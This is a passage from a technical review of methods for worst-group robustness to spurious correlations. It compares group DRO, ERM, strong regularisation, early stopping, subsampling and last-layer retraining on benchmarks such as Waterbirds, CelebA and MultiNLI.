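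For linear regression with more examples than parameters and no penalty, Bombari and Mondelli prove that the covariance is zero on average over the noise in the labels. This is consistent with the poor results of small ERM models in the 2020 experiments because the data are different. In Bombari and Mondelli's setting, the background gives no further information about the label once the main object is known, and a linear model can learn this from enough data. In the 2020 artificial data, the bird features are so noisy that the background does give further information, so a model can lower its average error by using it.

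A *ridge penalty*, which adds a multiple λ of the squared length of the parameters to the loss, makes linear regression rely on the background to some extent. The penalty favours solutions with small parameters, and the background may offer a cheaper way to predict part of the label. Bombari and Mondelli then consider an overparameterised model that applies a nonlinear function to many random projections of the input and learns only the final layer. They prove that this model makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with a penalty of

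**(2d/n) × r + (2d/(μ²p)) × λ.**

Here 2d is the number of input features, n the number of examples and p the number of random projections. The number μ measures the linear part of the nonlinear function, and r is the strength of its nonlinear part relative to its linear part. The first term is positive even when λ is zero, so overparameterisation acts like an explicit penalty and can make the model rely somewhat on the background.

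The size of the effect depends on the nonlinear function. In an example with 800 input features and 2,000 examples, the common function tanh gave a hidden penalty of about 0.05 and a clear reliance on the background, while a nearly linear function gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. Bombari and Mondelli also trained two-layer networks on coloured digits and on pictures of boats and trucks. These networks relied on the spurious feature even with a penalty close to zero.

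The theory also shows that tuning the penalty λ for average performance can select a model that relies on the background. For linear regression, when there are enough examples per feature and the main object's features are uncorrelated with one another and equally variable, the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance on the background is positive and increases with λ.

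## Regularisation, early stopping and adjustment for group size

A penalty on large parameters can make a model trained with ERM rely more on the background. With group DRO, a strong penalty makes the model rely less on the background, because it keeps the network from fitting every training example. Some training loss then remains, and the network can often reduce it for one group only by increasing it for another. The group weights determine which group's loss takes priority.

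### How a penalty restores the effect of the weights

Suppose groups A and B each have one training example, with true values of 0 and 1 respectively. For a training example, the model predicts t + s, where t is the same for both groups and s is a correction memorised for that example alone. For new examples, it predicts t. Each correction adds a penalty of λs², and t is not penalised.

If an example has weight q and t misses its true value by r, the best correction is s = qr/(q + λ). The weighted squared error plus the penalty then comes to

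**r² × qλ/(q + λ).**

When λ is much smaller than q, the fraction is close to λ, so the weight has almost no effect. The weight has its full effect when λ is much larger than q, because the fraction is then close to q. The table shows the best t when B has a weight of 0.9 and A has a weight of 0.1.

| Penalty λ | Best t | Error left on A's training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.0005 |
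| 0.1 | 0.643 | 0.321 |
| 1 | 0.839 | 0.763 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.884 |

Example B has nine times the weight of example A, so a model that couldn't memorise anything would set t to 0.9. With a weak penalty, the model memorises both examples and t stays halfway between them despite the weights. A strong penalty makes t depend on the weights, but the model then no longer fits its training data.

A second reason Group DRO needs the remaining error is that the adversary moves weight between groups only when their training losses differ.

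*Early stopping* means ending training before the network memorises the difficult examples. It works without any penalty, because the weights have most of their influence early in training.

### Results with strong penalties and short training

The standard penalty for ResNet50 is 0.0001 times the squared length of the parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised the 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, and used a learning rate of 0.00001 to keep training stable. In separate runs they kept the standard settings but stopped ResNet50 after one epoch and BERT after three. The table gives accuracies in per cent, first for ERM and then for group DRO.

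| Dataset and restraint | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, penalty 1.0 | 35.7 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 95.7 / 96.6 |
| CelebA, penalty 0.1 | 40.4 / 93.4 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 95.8 / 93.5 |
| Waterbirds, one epoch | 7.1 / 74.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 | 93.8 / 93.2 |
| CelebA, one epoch | 14.2 / 85.1 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 94.6 / 91.8 |
| MultiNLI, three epochs | 78.6 / 83.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 | 82.8 / 81.4 |

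(After one epoch, some test accuracies are higher than the training accuracies. This is probably because the training figures average over an epoch in which the network was still learning.)

Regularisation didn't help ERM. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% with standard settings to 21.3% with the strong penalty, and to 6.7% when training stopped after one epoch. A network that can't fit all the training data gets the lowest average loss by sacrificing accuracy on the smallest groups, and the training column shows that ERM did this. Group DRO kept training accuracy high on every group, and with a smaller generalisation gap, it kept most of that accuracy on new pictures.

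The poor ERM figures also make group DRO's advantage look larger than it is. Somebody who isn't using group DRO has no reason to regularise so strongly, so ERM with standard settings is the fairer comparison:

| Group DRO compared with standard ERM | Change in worst-group accuracy | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, penalty | +24.6 | −0.7 |
| Waterbirds, one epoch | +26.0 | −4.1 |
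| CelebA, penalty | +45.6 | −1.3 |
| CelebA, one epoch | +47.2 | −3.0 |
| MultiNLI, three epochs | +12.0 | −1.1 |

These gains are still large. On the two image datasets, the penalty worked nearly as well as early stopping and lowered average accuracy less. The one-epoch result on Waterbirds is weak evidence that the adversary itself helps, because the group weights stay close to equal in such a short run.

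Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10 for BERT on MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than it was without a penalty. Early stopping after three epochs did help, but BERT's developers also suggest training for three epochs. The early-stopped run was therefore close to normal practice for language models, while the 20-epoch run, which fitted nearly all the training data, was unusually long.

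The natural way to choose the penalty or the stopping point is to compare worst-group accuracies on validation data. This is easy on Waterbirds because its validation set is evenly split. A validation set of the same size (about 1,200 pictures) with the training set's mix would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, so one picture would change that group's accuracy by 7 points. Sagawa and colleagues expected tuning to be noisier with validation sets like this. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several correction methods with small, skewed validation sets and found that having so few minority examples made the choice of model and settings unreliable.

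### How strong the penalty has to be

Zhai and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, any reweighting method with a weak penalty, including group DRO, produces nearly the same outputs as ERM without a penalty. Their theorem concerns the squared error and a penalty on how far the parameters move from their starting values. If the average training loss ends up below ε, the network's output on any new input of length at most 1 differs from that of the unpenalised ERM network by an amount of order √ε, plus a term that vanishes as the width grows.

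The square root appears because the loss is a squared error, so a loss of ε corresponds to errors of order √ε on the training examples. In the fixed-feature regime, the change in the network's output on a new input is a fixed linear combination of the changes on the training examples, so two networks that nearly agree on every training example must also nearly agree on the new input. Reducing the training loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the largest possible difference between their outputs ten times smaller.

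Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with the linear model and six images of digits described earlier. With a penalty of 0.1, the training losses still went to zero, and ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters. With a penalty of 10, some training loss remained and the three solutions differed.

Their result for the logistic loss is weaker. The penalised network is guaranteed to agree with the max-margin classifier on a new input only if that classifier's output there is larger than a constant times 1/√(−log 2ε). This threshold falls slowly as ε shrinks, from 0.51 times the constant at ε = 0.01 to 0.28 times at ε = 0.000001. The theorem therefore allows weights to change the predictions near the decision boundary, even when the training loss is small.

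Both theorems give conditions under which a penalty can't make much difference. They don't guarantee that a stronger penalty will help, and on Waterbirds it harmed ERM's performance.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that their theory explains why strongly penalised methods do well on the worst group but show "a significant drop in training accuracy". On Waterbirds, however, the penalised group DRO network still classified 99.1% of the training pictures correctly. The theorem is about loss, and a penalised network can classify an example correctly with a small margin and a substantial loss, so this result doesn't contradict it. Training accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the penalty is strong enough, and training loss is a better one.

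These theorems assume that training continues for a long time, so they do not cover early stopping. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they cite benchmarks of more realistic problems where reweighting methods did not clearly beat ERM even with it.

### Adjusting for group size

A penalty reduces the generalisation gap but does not make it equal across groups. In the penalised group DRO network on Waterbirds, accuracy fell between training and test by 15.4 points for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and by 1.0 point for the largest. The smallest group's test accuracy was 84.6%, so its training accuracy must have been 100%. The network had fitted all 56 of the group's training pictures, even with a penalty 10,000 times the standard one. The group's training loss therefore gave the adversary little basis for putting weight on it, although it would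 do worst on new pictures.

Sagawa and colleagues dealt with this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss. If δ_g is group g's generalisation gap, minimising the worst test loss means minimising the largest value of L_g(θ) + δ_g. The gap is unknown during training, and they replaced it with a simple formula based on the number of examples n_g:

**min over θ of max over g of [L_g(θ) + C/√n_g].**

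The square root appears because, for a fixed model, the average loss over n_g random examples typically differs from the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n_g. The gap is larger for a trained model, because training adapts the parameters to those same examples. Standard bounds account for this by multiplying 1/√n_g by a measure of the model's capacity. The user chooses C, which stands in for that measure.

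With C = 2, the adjustments on Waterbirds are as follows.

| Group | Training examples | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.03 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.06 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.15 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.27 |

The adjustments C/√n_g don't depend on θ, so they don't change the gradient of any group's loss. They affect training only through the group weights, which now grow in proportion to exp(η_q(ℓ + C/√n_g)). If training makes the adjusted losses of the largest and smallest groups equal, the smallest group's training loss has to be about 0.23 lower than the largest group's. For example, if the loss on landbirds on land is 0.25, a probability of 0.78 for the correct class, the loss on waterbirds on land has to be about 0.02, a probability of 0.98. The adjustment would have no effect in ERM, because it would add the same constant to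 every model's average loss.

The adjustment can't replace regularisation. On Waterbirds, a network that fits every training example perfectly has a largest adjusted loss of 0.27, and no network can go lower because the smallest group's loss can't be negative. The perfectly fitted network is therefore still optimal, whether it relies on the birds or on the background.

Sagawa and colleagues tried whole-number values of C from 0 to 5, together with the strong penalties, and chose among them using the validation data. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7% on Waterbirds and from 93.5% to 93.4% on CelebA.

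On Waterbirds, the best value was C = 2, which made the groups' validation accuracies roughly equal. C = 4 was too large and improved accuracy on waterbirds on land while reducing it on landbirds on land. The formula depends only on group size, so it can't prevent this kind of overcorrection, and the user has to detect it on validation data.

The smaller gain on CelebA has two likely causes. Sagawa and colleagues note that the penalty had already made the gaps more similar there. The groups are also much larger, so the adjustments for the smallest and largest groups differ by only 0.12 even with C = 5, about half the difference with C = 2 on Waterbirds.

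### Changing the loss instead

Another approach lets the network fit all the training data but replaces the loss with one for which the weights still matter. Wang and colleagues proposed a *polynomially-tailed* loss. In its simplest version, it is a rescaled logistic loss for margins below 1 and 1/margin for margins above 1. More generally, the loss is proportional to 1/margin^α when the margin is large.

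With the logistic loss, a weight of 62 only subtracts about 4.1 from the margin. With the new loss, 62/margin equals 1/(margin/62), so the weight divides the margin by 62 however large it is. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent approaches the direction that minimises the sum of

**w_i/(margin of example i)^α**

over all parameter vectors of length 1 that classify every example correctly. Unlike the max-margin classifier, this solution depends on the weights w_i.

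The earlier example has points at x = −1 and x = 1, with a weight of 62 on the positive point. With the logistic loss, the boundary eventually returns to x = 0. With the polynomial tail and α = 1, the positive point's margin becomes ∛62 ≈ 3.96 times as large as the negative point's, and the boundary stays at about x = −0.60.

Because of the cube root, large differences in margin require extreme weights. In this example, making one margin 62 times the other would take a weight of 62³, or about 238,000. The cube also appears in Wang and colleagues' theory of imbalanced classes. For high-dimensional data in which one class has τ times as many examples as the other, they prove that weights of about τ³ can bring the error on a balanced test set to zero as the data grow. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier's error can stay at 1/8 or more.

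A loss with a polynomial tail was tested on 2% of CelebA, which left 33 pictures in the smallest group. ResNet50 was trained without regularisation until it fitted every picture, and each method's results were averaged over ten runs. Cross-entropy gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.1% both with and without fixed weights. The polynomial-tailed loss, with each weight raised to the power 2.5, gave 53.3%.

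The theorem and this comparison concern fixed weights. Zhai and colleagues note that the theorem extends to changing weights if they settle at positive limits, but this may not happen in group DRO. Wang and colleagues combined the new loss with group DRO, which raised its worst-group accuracy from 60.4% to 66.5%.

The 60.4% comes from group DRO with ordinary cross-entropy and no regularisation, and it is 17 points above ERM. The full CelebA dataset showed no such difference, but Waterbirds, which is also small, showed a similar one. Group DRO may keep more of its effect after a perfect fit when the dataset is small, though two cases are limited evidence.

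Early stopping was still the more effective remedy in these experiments. On a test set with equal groups, fixed weights and cross-entropy gave an average accuracy of 79.3% after full training and 84.9% with early stopping. Full training with the polynomial-tailed loss and squared weights reached 82.7%. Combining this loss with early stopping gave 85.9%, which was within the margin of error of the result for early stopping alone.

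### Whether recent networks still need strong regularisation

The experiments with ResNet50 and BERT date from 2019, and the newer evidence on penalties is thin. Fodeh and colleagues tested two strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, while training the language model Llama-3.2-3B with their variant of group DRO. Increasing it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss in all nine groups, by between 0.016 and 0.068. The group losses had ranged from about 0.22 to 0.34 and now ranged from 0.21 to 0.29. (They describe this as roughly halving the spread, but it is a reduction of about a third.)

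This is consistent with the 2019 results but doesn't isolate the interaction with group weights. Fodeh and colleagues report the comparison only for their own method. With only 1,268 training sentences, stronger weight decay might have helped ordinary fine-tuning just as much.

Vanishing losses remain a problem in recent work. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to classifiers that had already been trained in the ordinary way. They suggest that group DRO probably changed these classifiers very little because the losses were already minimal. The method is not usually applied to trained classifiers, so this result is weak evidence about group DRO used from the beginning of training.

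Early stopping has become part of how researchers compare methods. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports every method's result from the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy. Published results for group DRO may therefore depend on early stopping even when the method's description doesn't mention it.

One study suggests that regularisation matters mainly for the last layer of the network, which combines the learned features into a prediction. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, took networks trained in various ways and retrained only this layer on held-out data with equal groups. Most group DRO runs had poor worst-group accuracy at the end of training, but retraining the last layer raised it greatly and removed the need for early stopping.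 Retraining didn't improve the best early-stopped runs, whose last layers were apparently close to optimal. Networks trained with no weight decay also had good features by this test. So a network may give more weight to the background late in training without losing what it has learned about the birds.

If so, training only the last layer is another way to limit memorisation, because it leaves far fewer parameters to adjust. *Thumb on the Scale* examines how well fixed weights work in this case. The theory assumes two classes with normally distributed features and the squared error. If the smaller class makes up a share π of the data and the layer has δ parameters per example, the weight on the smaller class that gives both classes the same error is

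**(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ).**

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With π = 0.2 and one parameter for every five examples, the usual weight would be 4, but the formula gives 7. As δ approaches 0.4, the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight can make the two errors equal. In experiments on CelebA with straight hair as the label, smaller retraining sets also needed larger weights. In this setting, the weights gradually become less effective well before the layer has as many parameters as examples.

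## Comparison with balanced data and last-layer retraining

Group DRO usually combines equal sampling of the groups with an adversary that adjusts their weights. *Upweighting* and *subsampling* also use known groups, but balance them without an adversary. Upweighting gives examples from small groups more weight in the loss or samples them more often, and subsampling discards examples from large groups until all groups are the same size. Comparing group DRO with these methods shows how much the adversary adds to a balance fixed in advance.

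### Upweighting in the 2019 experiments

Sagawa and colleagues made this comparison in 2019. For upweighting, they trained networks by sampling every group with equal probability. They chose from the same set of penalties for ERM, upweighting and group DRO, and kept the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

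| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

On the two image datasets, upweighting alone achieved almost nine-tenths of group DRO's gain over ERM. Group DRO's lead over upweighting is 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, or about 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors. The standard errors account for the limited number of test examples but not for variation between training runs. Group DRO also had one more setting to tune, the adjustment for group size. That adjustment added 5.9 points on Waterbirds in the experiments with a strong penalty, so group DRO's lead on that dataset may depend on it.

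On MultiNLI, by contrast, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM, and group DRO beat upweighting by 12.9 points, or about six standard errors. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Equal sampling gives each of the six groups a sixth of the training examples regardless of its loss, while the adversary can put more weight on groups whose loss is still high.

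### A wider search over settings

Idrissi and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. They then chose the combination and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives the average worst-group test accuracy of the chosen runs. (It leaves out a seventh method, which tries to infer the small groups.)

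| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Upweighting classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Subsampling classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Upweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

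Group DRO has the highest mean, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, the same as upweighting groups and about one percentage point less than subsampling them. The three methods differed statistically significantly only on MultiNLI.

Group DRO might have done somewhat better with more tuning. Idrissi and colleagues fixed the step size for the group weights at 0.1, and they do not list the adjustment for group size among the settings they tried.

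Subsampling groups was much faster per epoch than group DRO, with a median of 5 minutes against 39, because its epochs contain far fewer examples. But a whole run doesn't always take less computation. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled runs took about 175 epochs of 224 pictures each, and the best group DRO runs took 6 epochs of 4,795, so the subsampled runs processed about a third more pictures. On CelebA, the subsampled runs processed about 55 times fewer.

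The researchers also measured how much each method depends on regularisation and on group labels in the validation data. The next table shows the means above minus the drops they report.

| How the settings were chosen | ERM | Upweighting groups | Subsampling groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By worst-group validation accuracy | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |
| The same, with weak penalties and no early stopping | 64.1 | 66.4 | 77.3 | 70.2 |
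| By average validation accuracy | 57.9 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 65.6 |

Without strong regularisation, group DRO lost 10.3 points and upweighting lost 12.0, but subsampling lost only 1.5. In the training curves, worst-group accuracy tended to peak early and then fall with group DRO and upweighting, but stayed fairly stable with subsampling. Subsampling is therefore safer for somebody who can't tune the penalty and the stopping point carefully.

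The last row shows the effect of having no group labels for validation. ERM chosen with group-labelled validation data scored 73.5%, higher than any method in the table scored without such data, even though three of the methods had group labels for the whole training set. If people can label only a few examples by group, it is best to label the validation set first.

### Why ERM did so much better than in 2019

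ERM's tuned worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% in the 2019 comparison to 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison. On CelebA it rose from 47.8% to 79.7%. Group DRO's advantage over ERM shrank from 27.7 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA, mainly because ERM's accuracy was higher, but also because Group DRO's was slightly lower.

Idrissi and colleagues don't explain the difference. Both studies used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so the stopping rule can't be the reason. The range of settings each study tried is a more likely reason. The 2019 search covered three penalties for each image dataset, each tied to one learning rate, and always used batches of 128 images. The later search drew from three learning rates, five penalties and seven batch sizes between 2 and 128. On Waterbirds, the five best combinations for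 ERM had an average batch size of 4.

The best ERM runs on CelebA also used batches of 128, so batch size can't explain the improvement there. Those runs combined a penalty of 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.0001. The 2019 experiments with strong penalties used the same penalty on CelebA but a learning rate ten times lower.

Other evidence suggests that tuning matters a great deal. Izmailov and colleagues didn't tune ERM for the worst group, and their ERM networks scored 69% on Waterbirds and 44% on CelebA, close to the 2019 results. On MultiNLI, where the 2019 experiments followed the standard recipe for BERT, the wider search raised ERM's accuracy by only about a point.

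Given these higher baselines, a comparison with a lightly tuned ERM network exaggerates the benefit of any special training method. The tuning that produces the higher baselines still needs group labels in the validation data.

### Why fixed balancing fell short on MultiNLI

Group DRO did better on MultiNLI in both comparisons, with accuracies of 77.7% and 78.0%. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that fixed balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Only about 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Balancing the groups completely removes the link between negation and contradiction, but subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs.

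They argue that upweighting with early stopping has a similar effect, since the network sees the small groups many times but only some of the examples in the large ones. This seems less convincing for MultiNLI, where their best upweighted runs lasted two epochs. If an epoch contains as many draws as there are training pairs, such a run would show the network about 64% of the largest group, while subsampling keeps 2.3% of it. The run would also show each of the 1,521 pairs in the smallest group about 45 times. Memorising those pairs could therefore matter as much as losing data from the large groups.

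The researchers propose that group DRO succeeds because its weights can reduce the use of a mild shortcut without forcing the groups into a fixed balance. They illustrate this with one pair of sentences, in which only the group DRO network relied on the crucial word "remembering". They call the example cherry-picked and didn't test the explanation by varying how common the shortcut was.

### Why discarding data works when upweighting doesn't

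Subsampling can help even a network that fits every training example. Upweighting leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, but subsampling removes examples that the classifier would otherwise have to fit.

The earlier example of memorisation had 950 majority examples and 50 minority ones. Fitting them took parameters with a squared length of 201 using the background and about 460 using the noisy bird feature, so the preference for small parameters favoured the background. If we keep only 50 of the majority examples, there are 100 examples left to fit. The bird feature still leaves some memorising to do for each one, but the squared length falls to about 46. Fitting them without the bird feature takes at least 100, so the preference for small parameters now favours the bird feature.

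In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues repeated their model-size experiments with subsampling instead of upweighting. With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average errors on CelebA, Waterbirds and the artificial data. On CelebA, a large subsampled network had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, though it used only 3.4% of the training data. The best upweighted network, a small one, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%.

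Discarding more than 95% of the data gives surprisingly competitive results. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data use it poorly. Pretraining probably also helps. Their ResNet50 had already been trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, so it didn't have to learn basic visual features from the 224 remaining Waterbirds pictures.

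### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the rest of the network. Suppose one feature is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, another is 1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land backgrounds, and their weights are 1 and 3. A gull in a forest gets a score of 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Changing the background weight from 3 to 0 raises the score to 1 and corrects the answer without changing any feature.

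*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, tries to make this kind of correction. Its steps are:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Remove the last layer and use the rest of the network to compute features for some held-out examples with group labels. ResNet50 gives 2,048 features per picture.
3. Choose equal numbers of examples from every group and fit a logistic regression to their features.
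4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets, average the resulting weights and use them as the new last layer.

Izmailov and colleagues used this method in their retraining experiments. The table gives their worst-group accuracies for networks trained with ERM and with early-stopped group DRO. FMOW is a set of satellite images from *WILDS*. Its classes are 62 types of building or land use, and its groups are regions of the world.

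| Dataset | ERM | ERM, retrained | Group DRO | Group DRO, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| CelebA | 44 | 89 | 91 | 91 |
| MultiNLI | 67 | 73 | 74 | 73 |
| CivilComments (coarse version) | 61 | 79 | 80 | 77 |
| FMOW | 31 | 42 | 33 | 43 |

On the first four datasets, retraining the last layer brought ERM to within two points of group DRO. When the last layers of both networks were retrained, the networks differed by at most two points on any dataset. The ERM network trained on Waterbirds must therefore have learned features that distinguish the birds, even though its original last layer relied heavily on the background. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO's gains come largely from weighting features better rather than learning better features.

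This conclusion applies most clearly to pretrained networks like those in the experiment, which had many of their features before they were trained on Waterbirds. A network trained from scratch on skewed data may have no good bird features for a new last layer to use.

DFR needs fewer group labels than group DRO, because the training data can stay unlabelled by group. But it needs enough held-out examples from the smallest group, and it fits the last layer directly to them, whereas group DRO used the held-out data only to choose settings.

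The choice of network can matter more than the choice between these methods. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, a more recent image network, with ERM and then retrained its last layer. Their models reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds, 92% on CelebA and 50% on FMOW.

### Realistic shifts

FMOW is a harder test than Waterbirds because both the mix of groups and the age of the images change between training and testing. The training images date from before 2016, and the test images from 2016 and 2017. Group DRO gained only two points over ERM. Retraining the last layer gained about ten, but the retraining images came from the same years as the test images, so newer data may account for part of that improvement.

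Evidence for special training methods is also weak on other realistic benchmarks. In their review of earlier work, Delzer and Bender cite *WILDS* and DomainBed, a collection of tests by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, among studies with mixed results. In some such studies, plain ERM matched or beat the methods designed to replace it.

One reason to expect this is that both benchmarks include data from sources that were absent from training, such as a new hospital or a different style of picture. Group DRO prepares a classifier for any mixture of its training groups, but data from a new hospital isn't such a mixture, so these tests go beyond what the method's objective covers. They are still relevant to anyone hoping that group DRO will make a classifier robust in general.

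### Very small datasets

In their own experiments from 2026, Delzer and Bender compared correction methods when data are scarce. Eight tests used two versions each of four datasets: artificial squares, smiling faces with watermarks, blond and non-blond faces, and tissue slides from two hospitals. A ninth used pictures of ovarian follicles. In the first eight, each training set had only 800 pictures, with 8 in each minority group, and each validation set had 2 per minority group.

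For each test, they trained a ResNet18 from random starting parameters with ERM, then applied every correction to that network. The table shows the results averaged over the nine tests. Methods that need group labels used the true ones.

| Correction | Average of the four groups' accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
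| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

The last three methods use techniques for explaining a network's decisions. P-ClArC looks for a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it. RR-ClArC instead trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction. CFKD alters each picture until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

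Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR in seven of the nine tests, but higher average group accuracy in only five. The tests put DFR at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender, to give every method the same data, retrained the last layer on pictures the network had already seen, usually just 32 of them. The network already classified most of these correctly with almost no loss, so it could learn little more from them. On the follicles, which provided 93 pictures per group, DFR beat group DRO on both measures. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage because it started from a trained network.

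CFKD's lead calls for some caution because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was another network trained on balanced data and gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Bender had also helped to develop CFKD. RR-ClArC is a fairer comparison because it used the same group labels as group DRO, and it had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO in seven tests. However, small changes in RR-ClArC's settings could change its results drastically, which is a serious problem when there are only two validation pictures per minority group.

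These experiments show that group DRO isn't always the best use of group labels when data are very scarce. They provide less evidence about how DFR performs with a pretrained network and a reasonable held-out set, the setting it was designed for.

### Accuracy and reliable uncertainty

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, compared methods under conditions that suit last-layer training better. They used four pretrained networks on both Waterbirds and CelebA, and trained only a last layer on the fixed features. DFR had the best worst-group accuracy with all four networks on Waterbirds and with one on CelebA. A last-layer version of group DRO was best with the other three on CelebA.

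With ResNet50, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.0 | 41.6 |
| Subsampling groups | 63.2 | 75.3 |
| Last-layer group DRO | 65.4 | 75.7 |
| DFR | 81.2 | 85.1 |

Last-layer group DRO was barely better than subsampling here. All these figures are well below the best published results, partly because the researchers chose a simple training procedure for the underlying network. The figures are more useful for comparing last-layer methods than for judging group DRO applied to a whole network.

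The study was mainly about *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one. It uses held-out data to set a threshold for how unlikely a label can be before it is left out, so that the sets contain the true label at a chosen rate, in this case 90%. The usual method applies the same threshold to every example. With features from the image-and-text model CLIP and a last layer trained with ERM, the sets contained the true label for 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of those showing waterbirds on land.

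Suppose the procedure includes any label with a probability of at least 0.6. If the classifier typically gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.3 for waterbirds on land, the procedure usually leaves out their true label. A separate threshold of 0.2 for that group would include it. For a new picture with a land background, the procedure compares the probability of "waterbird" with the threshold for waterbirds on land, and the probability of "landbird" with the threshold for landbirds on land. It therefore needs to know or predict the background, but not the true label.

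Separate thresholds raised the worst group's coverage in the CLIP example from 51% to 85% without retraining. DFR with a single threshold also reached 85%. Across the eight settings, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 35.8 points with a single threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds.

The same thing happened when Octadion and colleagues trained an entire ResNet50. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 73.8% and coverage with a single threshold from 56.8% to 73.3%. With separate thresholds, coverage was about 86% for both ERM and group DRO.

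This is partly true by construction, because each group's threshold is set to reach the target for that group. Sets can also reach the target by containing both labels, which gives the user no information when there are only two. Better training still helps by making the sets smaller. In the CLIP example, the worst group's sets contained 1.28 labels on average with ERM and 1.16 with the best of the other methods, though the evidence across settings was too weak to rank the methods. Separate thresholds can reflect the classifier's uncertainty about waterbirds on land more accurately, but they don't make the classifier better at recognising them.

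## The choice of groups: wrong labels, missing labels and groups that stay hard

All methods that use group labels take the list of groups as given. Group DRO depends heavily on this list because it prepares a model only for mixtures of the listed groups. If somebody divided the Waterbirds pictures by time of day instead of background, the adversary could give evening pictures more weight, but it couldn't single out the waterbirds on land.

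### When the groups don't match the shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of a poor list of attributes on CelebA, where models can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. They replaced the gender labels with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four distractors: glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Five yes-or-no attributes and two hair colours make 2⁶ = 64 groups. With a strong penalty, group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM.

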